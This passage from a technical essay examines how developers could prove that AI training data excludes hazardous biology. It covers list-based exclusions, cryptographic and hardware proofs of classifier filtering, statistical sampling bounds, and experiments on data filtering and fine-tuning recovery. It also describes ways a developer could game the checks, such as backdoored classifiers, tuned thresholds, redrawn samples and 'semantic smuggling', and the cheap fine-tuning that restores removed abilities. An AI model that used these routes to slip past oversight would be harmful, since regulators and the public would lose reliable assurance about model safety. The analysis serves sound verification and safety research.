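Omohundro also used bridges as a comparison. Engineers have no proof that a bridge will never fall, but they have design rules. Software could prove that a design follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the engineer. A critic in the discussion objected that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that followed every rule. Rules for training data have the same weakness if the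 developer, or whoever wrote the documents, wants hazardous text to get through.

Another participant compared the problem to one in software. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its own memory, but a proof that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would have to cover every database it might encounter. Proving that a document is not hazardous poses the same difficulty, because the hazard lies in what the document could do to things outside it.

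The best reply to all this is that a regulator doesn't need an exact definition. Omohundro said that where people can't tell what is safe, they should be extremely conservative, and that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. Applied to training data, this means choosing a property S that is easy to check and so broad that every hazardous document has it:

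if H(d), then S(d)

If the developer then proves that no document has property S, it follows that none is hazardous. S could be "contains any of 50,000 biological terms" or "comes from anywhere except these 200 publishers of law reports".

This is a good argument, and it shows that we may be able to prove something useful even if we can't define hazard. Someone still has to judge whether every hazardous document has property S, and no proof will settle that. A regulator can make the assumption more plausible by making S broader, but this also excludes more harmless text. A very broad S could work for a developer building a model for tax lawyers, but one building a model for doctors would lose the vaccine review, the textbook and the history, and much of what makes the model useful. For a general-purpose model, Dickson's conclusion seems right, at least for now.

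### Turning a content claim into a list claim

Developers already use simple properties of this kind. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues say they excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. They did this to avoid releasing a model that could design dangerous human viruses.

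"This corpus would not help anyone design a dangerous virus" is a content claim. "No sequence in this corpus has a label on the excluded list" is a list claim. If ℓ(d) is the label attached to sequence d, and V is the list of excluded labels, the list claim is:

for every d ∈ D, ℓ(d) ∉ V

A developer can prove this with the methods in the earlier sections. The developer hashes each sequence together with its label, so the Merkle root fixes both. An authority signs V, and anyone with the data can then look up each label in V. Brixi and colleagues didn't do any of this, but they released the full dataset, so anyone can inspect it.

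The proof is reliable only if the labels are correct. Public sequence databases contain many mistakes, and *Terminating contamination* (Steinegger and Salzberg, 2020) found more than two million contaminated entries. Wrong labels usually come from data-entry errors or from researchers misidentifying their samples, according to *Ten common issues with reference sequence databases and how to mitigate them*. If somebody files an animal virus as a virus of bacteria, it stays in the corpus and the proof still passes. Wrong labels can also make a strict rule exclude harmless sequences. *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* describes how a harmless gene that researchers use as a marker can be filed under Ebola because someone uploaded it joined to a snippet of that virus.

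Evo 2's exclusion depends on labels for the host each virus infects, which are especially uncertain. Brixi and colleagues carried the exclusion over from an earlier dataset, OpenGenome. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* lists OpenGenome's sources, which include viruses of bacteria and similar microbes from a database called IMG/VR. Sequences from IMG/VR were also used for *IPEV*, a program that tells such viruses apart from those of eukaryotes, and its developers did not regard their host labels as manually curated. OpenGenome contained over two million sequences from viruses and plasmids (small loops of DNA found in bacteria). If one in 10,000 had the wrong host label, about 200 sequences would be mislabeled.

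Some sequences have no useful label. The dataset for Evo 2 added 854 billion letters of DNA from metagenomes, which are mixtures of genetic material from everything living in a sample from, for example, seawater or an animal's gut. Brixi and colleagues describe removing short and duplicate sequences from this material but don't mention screening it for viruses, though an earlier stage of processing may have included this. Even a correct label can mislead, because it describes the whole record. For example, the human genome is labeled "human", although about 8% of it consists of the remains of ancient viruses.

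The list also can't rule out hazards that aren't on it. Evo 2's exclusion covers viruses but not bacteria, and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and gonorrhoea are among the species Brixi and colleagues used to test the model. Yet Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, which announced Evo 2, says that the scientists "excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms". A regulator who read only the announcement would think the exclusion was much broader than it is. Showing that the training data excludes everything on a list also doesn't establish what the model can do. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's internal activity can still be used to predict how virulent a virus is.

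A regulator can reduce some of these problems by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A rule that every sequence must have a label from an approved list of species would exclude unlabelled sequences by default. Under that rule, Evo 2 would have lost most or all of its metagenomes, which made up nearly a tenth of the dataset. The equivalent for text would be a list of approved publishers, subject headings or publication dates. A developer could prove that every document came with an approved catalogue entry, but someone would still have to decide which entries to approve and whether the catalogue is accurate.

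## What can be proved about a filter?

Most web pages have no catalogue entry or reliable label, so a developer who wants to keep hazardous biology out of a general text corpus usually relies on a classifier. The developer can prove what score the classifier gave each document, but not that the score was right.

### The claim in full

Suppose a developer has an unfiltered corpus D with root r. It runs a classifier C on every document and keeps those that score below a threshold t. The kept documents form a smaller corpus K, with its own root r′. If h is the classifier's published hash, the full claim is:

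root(D) = r, root(K) = r′, hash(C) = h, and K = {d ∈ D : C(d) < t}

For example, if four documents score 0.02, 0.31, 0.77 and 0.08 and t is 0.5, K must consist of the first, second and fourth. The membership claim has to refer to r′, because the developer trains on K. A regulator who only wants to know that nothing in K scored 0.5 or more would not need r. But r also fixes what the filter removed, which an auditor may want to examine later.

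The hash has to cover everything that affects a score, including the weights, the tokeniser, the rounding rules and the treatment of long documents. Many small classifiers read at most 512 tokens at once. If C reads only the first 512 tokens of a 1,000-token paper, a protocol in the second half doesn't affect the score, and the claim is still true. A better C would score overlapping windows and return the highest score. It should also read the text after the data loader has cleaned it, so that a developer can't disguise a decoding step as cleaning and recover hazardous text after scoring.

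### Fixing the classifier before the corpus

For any classifier and any finite corpus, there is a threshold that every document passes. If the highest score is 0.93, the developer can set t to 0.94 and remove nothing. A developer who also chooses the classifier after assembling the corpus could train 100 classifiers and publish the one that flags the fewest of its documents, or build in a back door that gives a low score to any document containing a certain phrase. In each case the claim would be true and the proof would verify. Somebody other than the developer should therefore fix C and t before the developer assembles the corpus.

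Publishing C early creates the opposite problem, because anyone who wants hazardous text to pass the filter can rewrite it until its score drops below t. A regulator could avoid both problems by first publishing only a single hash of C, t and a secret random string together. The developer would then publish r, the regulator would reveal C and t, and the developer would run the filter, so neither side could adapt its choice to the other's. This works only once per classifier, because the next developer will have seen C.

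Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a protocol in which the developer commits to the filter's hash together with the dataset's root. This stops the developer from changing the filter once training starts, but it could still choose a filter to suit a corpus it had already assembled.

### Running the classifier again

A verifier with a copy of D can establish the claim by running C on every document and rebuilding both Merkle trees. If C has 124 million weights, the same as GPT-2, running it takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 2.5 × 10¹¹ for a 1,000-token document. A GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 2.5 milliseconds per document, or about 700 hours for the billion-document corpus. Running C on the whole corpus would cost less than $2,000 at $2.50 an hour, the rental price that Solberg (2026) quotes in *Sable* for a recent NVIDIA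 GPU.

Rounding can cause disputes, because two types of GPU might score the same document 0.4999 and 0.5001. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly, so a verifier could reproduce the developer's scores on different machines. The two sides could also choose a classifier that uses only whole numbers. A simpler option is for the developer to discard every document that scores within, say, 0.001 of the threshold, so that small rounding differences can't change whether a kept document passes.

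The main drawback is that the verifier needs to see every document, including the hazardous ones the filter removed, which a regulator may not want to copy.

### Attesting the filter run

A developer that wants to keep its documents private can run C inside a trusted execution environment. The program copies each document into protected memory, then hashes and scores that same copy. Because a filter reads each document once, in order, the program can build both Merkle trees as it goes, and nobody can swap a document between the hashing and the scoring. At the end, the hardware signs a statement such as:

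Sign(hash(program), "filter", h, t, r, r′, challenge)

In the PAL\*M experiments, attestation increased the time for a multiple-choice evaluation by 13%. That job is fairly similar to filtering, since both involve running a model on many short texts. The same overhead would add about $240 to the cost of running the filter. The verifier would still have to trust the chip makers, the reviewer of the program and whoever guards the machine.

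### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Inference means running a trained model on an input. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a committed model gives a particular output, while hiding the model, the input or both. It is much easier to produce than a proof of training, which must also cover gradients and a long chain of weight updates. For each document the filter keeps, the developer would prove that it knows a text d that lies under r and satisfies C(d) < t.

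Proof systems that run on ordinary processors are too slow for a billion documents. *NanoZK* (2026) projects that a single processor would take about 14 minutes to prove one run of GPT-2. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds on 32 processor threads for an input of only 16 tokens. Solberg cites about 22 seconds for another system, zkGPT. At that speed, 1,000 machines would need nine months to cover the corpus. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) took 14 seconds on a laptop, compared with 237 seconds for an older system, but its test model had only 250,000 weights.

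Two systems that use GPUs are far faster for their size. Solberg designed Sable to prove every rounding step of a language model exactly. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights. It needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token, depending on the length and number of texts, which is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, a system from 2024.

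Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the other system, FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second on one H100, for a model that uses about 17 billion weights per token. This works out to 0.53 trillionths of a second per weight per token, roughly the same as the first system.

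At these rates, a classifier with 124 million weights would need 0.06 to 0.09 GPU-seconds per 1,000-token document. The billion-document corpus would take 18,000 to 28,000 GPU-hours and cost about $44,000 to $69,000. These figures are extrapolated from much larger models, and a small classifier might use the GPU less efficiently. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a developer that spends $100 million on a training run could afford it.

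| Method | GPU time per document | Cost for a billion documents | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | 0.0025 seconds | about $1,900 | its own copy of the corpus |
| Attestation | 0.003 seconds | about $2,100 | chip makers, code review and guards |
| Proof of inference | 0.06 to 0.09 seconds | $44,000 to $69,000 | cryptography and the proof software |

### What a proof for a whole corpus still needs

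Neither GPU system was built for filtering. FlashProve hides the model's weights, whereas a developer proving the classifier claim needs to hide the documents. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so it suits a verifier who may see the text. According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof by default covers the single most likely next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. This fits filtering well, because a language model acting as a filter could give its verdict as one token, "yes" or "no".

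The developer also has to prove that each text lies under r. The proving time depends heavily on the hash function used for the Merkle tree. Hashing a 4,000-byte document and its 30-step path with SHA-256 means processing 123 blocks of 64 bytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 7,500 constraints per block, so at a million constraints per second the proof would take nearly a second, ten times as long as proving the classifier. Solberg measured less than 3 microseconds per block for another hash function, BLAKE3, so using it would cut the total to under a millisecond. A developer can save more work by proving neighbouring documents together. A proof that covers 1,024 of them can rebuild their whole branch of the tree, so it needs only one path from the top of that branch to r.

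The proofs take up a lot of space. Pogorelec reports that a FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Even if the proofs for a small classifier were 100 times smaller, a billion of them would take up about 200 terabytes, nearly 50 times the size of the corpus. Someone would have to merge them into a much smaller proof. Solberg has built only part of what this requires, so a compact proof for a whole corpus is still some way off.

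Exact proofs also change the classifier slightly, because these systems need a version that works in whole numbers. Solberg's integer version of the 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test on Wikipedia text. Converting a filter this way could move some documents across the threshold. This is acceptable if the integer version is the published C and auditors measure its mistakes instead of the original's.

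*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster protocol. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, while the new protocol committed to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and opened one in 0.007 milliseconds. It is faster because it relies on "separability assumptions" instead of cryptographic ones. Those assumptions may be good enough for a customer checking a supplier, but a developer trying to get particular documents past a filter would have a strong reason to look for cases where they fail.

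A verifier also has to trust the proof software. The FlashProve team proved its protocol sound in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and wrote one of its two verifier programs in Lean. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

### Proving a random sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper kind of proof, which they call a data-content attestation. The developer doesn't prove that every document passed. It proves that the share of documents the classifier flags is below a stated limit:

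1. The developer commits to the dataset's root, the hash of a public classifier and the limit.
2. A random process that the developer can't predict or influence selects documents from the dataset.
3. For each one, the developer proves inside the cryptographic proof that the document has a valid Merkle path and that the classifier gave it a certain verdict.
4. The verifier uses the share flagged in the sample to calculate an upper limit for the whole dataset, with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

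A filter doesn't have to match the training hardware, so the regulator can specify a classifier that works in whole numbers. The team's main design proves floating-point arithmetic because it has to match what the GPUs did during training, but that would be a poor choice for a filter. At 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, proving that the 124-million-weight classifier ran correctly on one document would take about 10¹³ constraints, or four months on one GPU at the assumed speed, unless the verifier also sampled within each calculation.

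The team cautions that claims about content are harder to check than claims about computing power. If a developer trains a larger model than it declared, its Merkle tree of weights will have the wrong shape, which a single opening can reveal. Extra training steps produce extra network traffic, which a device on the cables can count. Because of these structural checks, the team estimates that an audit of computing power would cost $15,000 to $25,000. A hazardous document is harder to detect because its leaf in the tree looks like any other. For "semantic smuggling", meaning hazardous content hidden inside the committed dataset, the team expects an audit to need closer to 500 random challenges to the training run, at a cost of about $7 million.

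### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose the sample contains m documents and the classifier flags a share f of them. If p is the share it would flag in the whole corpus, Hoeffding's inequality says that

P(p ≥ f + ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives ε = √(ln 20 ÷ 2m). With a million samples and none flagged, f is 0 and ε is √(3.0 ÷ 2,000,000), or about 0.0012. The developer has shown that the classifier would flag at most 0.12% of the corpus. In a corpus of one billion documents, that is still up to 1.2 million.

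Hoeffding's inequality gives such a weak bound because it must hold for any value of p, including values near 50%, where random samples vary most. When no sampled document is flagged, the verifier can instead use the exact probability that m random documents all pass, which is (1 − p)ᵐ. For a million samples, this falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million, which leaves at most 3,000 documents that the filter would flag. This bound is 400 times tighter than Hoeffding's and uses the same sample. Hoeffding's inequality would require 166 billion samples to reach 3 in a million, far more than the number of documents.

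| Documents sampled, with none flagged | Hoeffding limit on flagged documents | Exact limit | Approximate cost of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 million | 300,000 | under $1 |
| 1 million | 1.2 million | 3,000 | $50 |
| 100 million | 120,000 | 30 | $5,000 |
| All 1 billion | 0 | 0 | $50,000 |

The sample has to be unpredictable, and the developer must not be able to redraw it. If the corpus contains 3,000 documents that the classifier would flag, one sample in 20 will contain none of them, so a developer who could keep redrawing would soon get a sample that passes.

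To show that the corpus contains no more than 250 flagged documents, the verifier would need a sample of about 12 million documents with none flagged. To rule out even one flagged document with 95% confidence, the sample would have to include 95% of the corpus. If the cost estimates are roughly right, a regulator using a small classifier might as well require a proof for every document. Sampling makes more sense for large classifiers, since proving a filter with 32 billion weights on the whole corpus would cost $11 million to $18 million at Sable's speed.

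A developer could also build the check into the training proof. Akgül and colleagues use committed counters to enforce quotas on labelled examples. If the label were "scored t or above by C" and the quota were zero, a developer who trained on a flagged document couldn't complete the proof.

### Correct execution, wrong judgment

Checking every document removes the sampling error but not the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 100,000 documents in D are hazardous, and the classifier's recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, is 99%. The filter removes 99,000 and leaves 1,000 in K. All 1,000 scored below t, so the claim is true and the proof is valid. If recall were 90%, 10,000 would remain and the proof would still be valid.

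In an example from Allen and colleagues, trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof can certify which program processed a car's video, but not that the program recognises stop signs.

The regulator therefore needs evidence about recall, and this has to come from people who can recognise a hazardous document. (Measurements of real filters are the subject of the next section.)

### What expert audits add

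One way to measure recall is to collect documents that experts consider hazardous and count how many C flags. If C flags all 300 documents in a test set, the exact calculation used for samples gives a miss rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, up to 1,000 of 100,000 hazardous documents could still get through. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, C would have to flag every document in a set of about 3,000. Experts might struggle to find that many hazardous documents, and the collection would itself need guarding.

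This calculation also assumes that the test set resembles the hazardous documents in the corpus. If the experts choose well-known papers in English, they learn little about how well C catches forum posts, badly scanned theses or text in other languages. The test set should also stay secret, because a developer who had it could train C to flag exactly those documents.

Experts can avoid the problem of unrepresentative test sets by reading a random sample of K. But if only 1,000 hazardous documents remain among a billion, even a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none.

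They can do better by reading more of the documents that only just passed. Suppose t is 0.5, a million documents scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and 500 of the 1,000 missed documents are among them. In a random sample of 10,000 from this group, experts would find about five hazardous documents. They would then estimate that the whole group contains 500, with a 95% range of roughly 160 to 1,200. That might convince a regulator to lower the threshold. But they would learn nothing about the other 500, which scored below 0.3. A protocol written in code words might score 0.01, and it would be as hard to find as before.

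The experts' own mistakes can also make C's measured recall too high, particularly if C makes the same ones. Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous documents, of which experts recognise 900. If C flags 891 of those 900 and only 50 of the 100 that the experts missed, its measured recall is 99% but its true recall is 94.1%.

A developer can prove much about how an audit was done. A random value published after the corpus root can determine the sample, the experts can sign their labels, and anyone can check the arithmetic. This would stop a developer from commissioning ten audits and publishing the best one, provided the regulator registers each audit in advance. But recall is still an estimate with a margin of error, and even if the sample contains no misses, the upper limit on misses stays above zero.

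### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a formal proof that no small change to a particular input can alter a classifier's verdict. The proof requires an exact definition of "small", such as replacing up to four words with others from a fixed list.

Suppose an analysis of C shows that replacing one word can change a document's score by at most 0.07. If a document scores 0.80 and the threshold is 0.5, its score will be at least 0.52 after four replacements, so C is certain to flag every such version. Five replacements might lower the score to 0.45, so the certificate covers at most four. Unlike testing, this method doesn't require trying every version. If 100 words in a document each have four possible substitutes, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ combinations.

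This helps against someone who changes a few words of a known hazardous paper to get it past the filter. It helps much less against a paraphrase, which changes most of the words and so falls outside any small limit.

A certificate can also be valid when the verdict is wrong. If C gives a hazardous paper a score of 0.10, five replacements can raise it to 0.45 at most, and the certificate then proves that C will miss the paper and all its close variants. A program that gives every document a score of zero would be certifiably robust to any change, but its recall would be zero.

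A small change in wording can also greatly change the hazard. For example, changing one number might turn a protocol that fails into one that works. If a certificate covers both versions, C must give them the same verdict, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

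## How well do real filters work, and how much do their misses matter?

To find out what a model learns from the documents a filter misses, researchers train one model on a full corpus and another on a filtered copy, then compare what the two know. They need the experiment because nobody can calculate the answer from the filter's error rates. Most teams that publish such experiments use a safer stand-in for weapons knowledge, such as general virology or medicine, so their results are evidence about hazardous biology only by analogy.

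### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran one of the most detailed public experiments of this kind, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their stand-in was the material covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. Experts wrote the questions to be related to biological threats but harmless in themselves, and the benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics. The filter worked in two stages:

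1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers. The team dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.
2. A small classifier called ModernBERT, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document in chunks. It rejected the document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team set the threshold this low because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

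The blocklist on its own removed 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main corpus, or about 34.5 million. It also removed 9.36% of a smaller, more scientific collection used for the last stage of training. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed from the smaller collection to 4.96%, because it let many flagged documents back in. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute needed less than 1% as much as training.

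The blocklist's measured recall was 98.0% on a test set of scientific papers and the same papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were on the target topics, was 58%. When the team added web pages to the test set, recall rose to 98.2% and precision fell to 44%. Both changes happened because the team added only pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so every page on the target topics counted as a correct detection and every other page as a false alarm. The tests therefore can't show how many relevant web pages the blocklist misses, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

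The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, using different combinations of the two stages. They measured biology knowledge in two ways because a model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The first was WMDP-Bio without the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second was a completion test, which hides the options from the model and compares the probabilities it assigns to each answer.

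| Main corpus | Last stage | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | no filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| blocklist | blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| blocklist | blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| blocklist and classifier | blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| blocklist and classifier | blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

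Every filter lowered the completion score to about the level of guessing, with little or no loss of general ability. But the multiple-choice scores stayed 9 to 12 points above guessing. Some knowledge may have survived, or the models may have used shortcuts that the team's screening missed.

### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the benchmark's papers in two passes, totaling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning far longer than models with safeguards added after training, because those safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the later safeguards.

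The protection looks weaker when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50, and that an attacker could undo the filter for less than $100. Their estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model.

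An attacker may not need to train a filtered model if they can put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the same papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to use text it is given, so a model with a web search tool could look up what its training left out. A person could find the same text, though, so the model may add little. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, stopped the models from using the abstracts in this way. No tested combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

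### Anthropic's study, and why test scores mislead

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers built six kinds of classifier and tested most of them on documents written by a language model. The harmful examples were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones answers to ordinary science questions. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A classifier that prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

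The team then trained new models on filtered data. With the small classifier, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, and the team found no significant drop in the model's harmless abilities. But when they added the Claude-based classifier, which had the best test score, as a second step, accuracy on harmful questions was slightly higher than with no filtering. The team suspects this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the test.

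Because of such differences, nobody can rank filters by their published accuracy figures. *Deep Ignorance* measured its 98% recall on papers much like those that supplied the blocklist, while Anthropic's study measured its 0.96 on text that a model wrote on request. A fair comparison has to use the trained models, which must have the same size, training data and test questions.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

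Document filters discard harmless text along with hazardous text, and they miss hazardous passages in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from a corpus of English documents because a few of them quoted French phrases. They therefore built a classifier that judges each token in context, so it can distinguish "virus" in a medical article from "virus" in one about computers. The training program skips the flagged tokens when it computes the model's errors. In one version, it also replaces them with a placeholder so that the model never sees them.

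They used medicine as the stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They measured the result as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the compute, the slowdown is 30-fold. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Prediction error falls slowly as compute grows, so these factors look more dramatic than the differences in error. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

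The token classifier had a lower F1 score than the document classifier, 0.894 against 0.941, but it was the better filter. The two scores measure different tasks, and labelling every word correctly is harder than labelling a whole page.

Token filtering would complicate the proofs described earlier. The training examples would no longer be complete pieces of approved documents, so the data loader's specification would have to include the classifier and its decision on every token.

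### Methods that expect labelling errors

Some researchers train on the hazardous text deliberately, confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of weights, and delete those weights afterwards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their version GRAM. It works as follows:

1. Add a few small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject, such as virology.
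2. When a batch contains virology, switch on the virology module and always update it. Update the rest of the model only part of the time (half the time, in their main experiment).
3. When a batch contains ordinary text, update the main part of the model. Occasionally switch on a random module as well, so that the main part learns to work with or without it.
4. After training, remove the virology module for users who shouldn't have it.

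The team tested this on a model with 800 million weights, using about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering out its subject, and the resulting model resisted a short fine-tuning attack about as well as a filtered one. When only part of the sensitive text had labels, GRAM removed the ability far better than filtering did.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) offers an explanation for this tolerance, based on a related method. Once the removable weights begin to specialise in a subject, even unlabelled text on that subject changes them much more than ordinary text does. What the model learns from missed documents is therefore stored mostly in the weights that the developer will delete, whereas with an ordinary filter it stays in the model.

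In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with active suppression. They remove the most medical documents, which hold 20% of the corpus's tokens, and train on the rest. After every 50 normal training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction, using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make it predict as well as an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million when filtering was used alone.

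But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model had trained on. Classifier errors also matter more here, because suppressing a harmless document makes the model worse at something useful. A medical document that the classifier misses stays in the normal training data, and suppression can counteract it only if the effect spreads beyond the suppressed documents. Glarou and Jaggi didn't vary the quality of their classifier to see how much this matters.

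| Study | What the team removed | Stand-in subject | Largest model (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | documents, about 5 to 9% of each collection | dual-use biology | 6.9 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | documents above a harm score | weapons-related science | "medium" |
| Rathi and Radford | individual tokens | medicine | 1.8 billion |
| Roland and colleagues | part of the trained model | virology and three other subjects | 5 billion |
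| Glarou and Jaggi | documents, then suppression | medicine | 1.03 billion |

### What developers disclose

Companies say much less about the filters they use in their own products. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model card for its open-weight model that it "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers do some basic filtering. But in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they knew it had worked. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, a member of that team, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. An outsider therefore can't compare these filters with the published ones,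 even with a valid proof that a filter had run.

### Models of genes and proteins

Developers of models trained on biological sequences can filter by label instead of by meaning. Evo 2's developers did this to exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 consequently did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. The protein model ESM3 also got noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses when its developers left out viral proteins.

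To test whether the ability returns, some members of the same team fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. It got better at predicting other human viruses it had never seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape the immune system. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* describes similar tests, which compare Evo 2's outputs and internal activity before and after fine-tuning. These tests can't measure how much of the lost ability came back, because there is no version of Evo 2 trained on the unfiltered data to compare against.

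Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training both versions themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and trained some models on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. The filter reduced larger models' ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins more than it did smaller models'. The unfiltered models got much better at this task from the smallest size to the largest, while the filtered models improved only 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

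Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored average performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. In the model with 650 million weights, it cost about $5 to recover performance on viruses that the team classed as pathogens of concern, and no more than about $2 for influenza A. An attacker could also recover some performance without viral data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations, though an unfiltered model with the same extra training still did better.

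### Biosecurity data levels

If fine-tuning is this cheap, the remaining obstacle is getting the data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | nothing of special concern; this covers most biological data |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes |
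| BDL-2 | for virus families that could cause animal pandemics: which hosts they infect, how they cross to humans, how they survive outside a host or evade detection |
| BDL-3 | for families likely to infect humans: how they spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment |
| BDL-4 | for families likely to cause human pandemics: what makes a variant worse than known natural strains |

BDL-0 data would stay open. Controls on the higher levels would range from access logs to secure computing environments, where approved researchers could run their programs on the data but not take it away. The proposal would apply to newly created data and would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) refers to an appeal from more than 100 researchers to prevent misuse of biological AI. *AI's big biosecurity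 blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reported that the plan's supporters want to protect only a narrow range of data.

If each record had an official level, a developer could make a list claim, as in the earlier Evo 2 example, instead of relying on a classifier.

The levels rest on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that measurements of what viruses do are especially important for dangerous abilities. This may be wrong, because they note that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. The results from Maiwald and colleagues are fairly encouraging on a related point. When they removed only some virus families, performance dropped mainly on those families, so training on the remaining families didn't make up for the loss. But most of the viral sequences an attacker would need for these protein models are already public, and controls on new data can't make them private again.

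### How much does the missed text matter?

No filter in these experiments was perfect, yet almost all of them weakened the targeted ability. This suggests that a model's knowledge of a broad subject decreases as relevant text is removed from its training data, even if some of that text remains.

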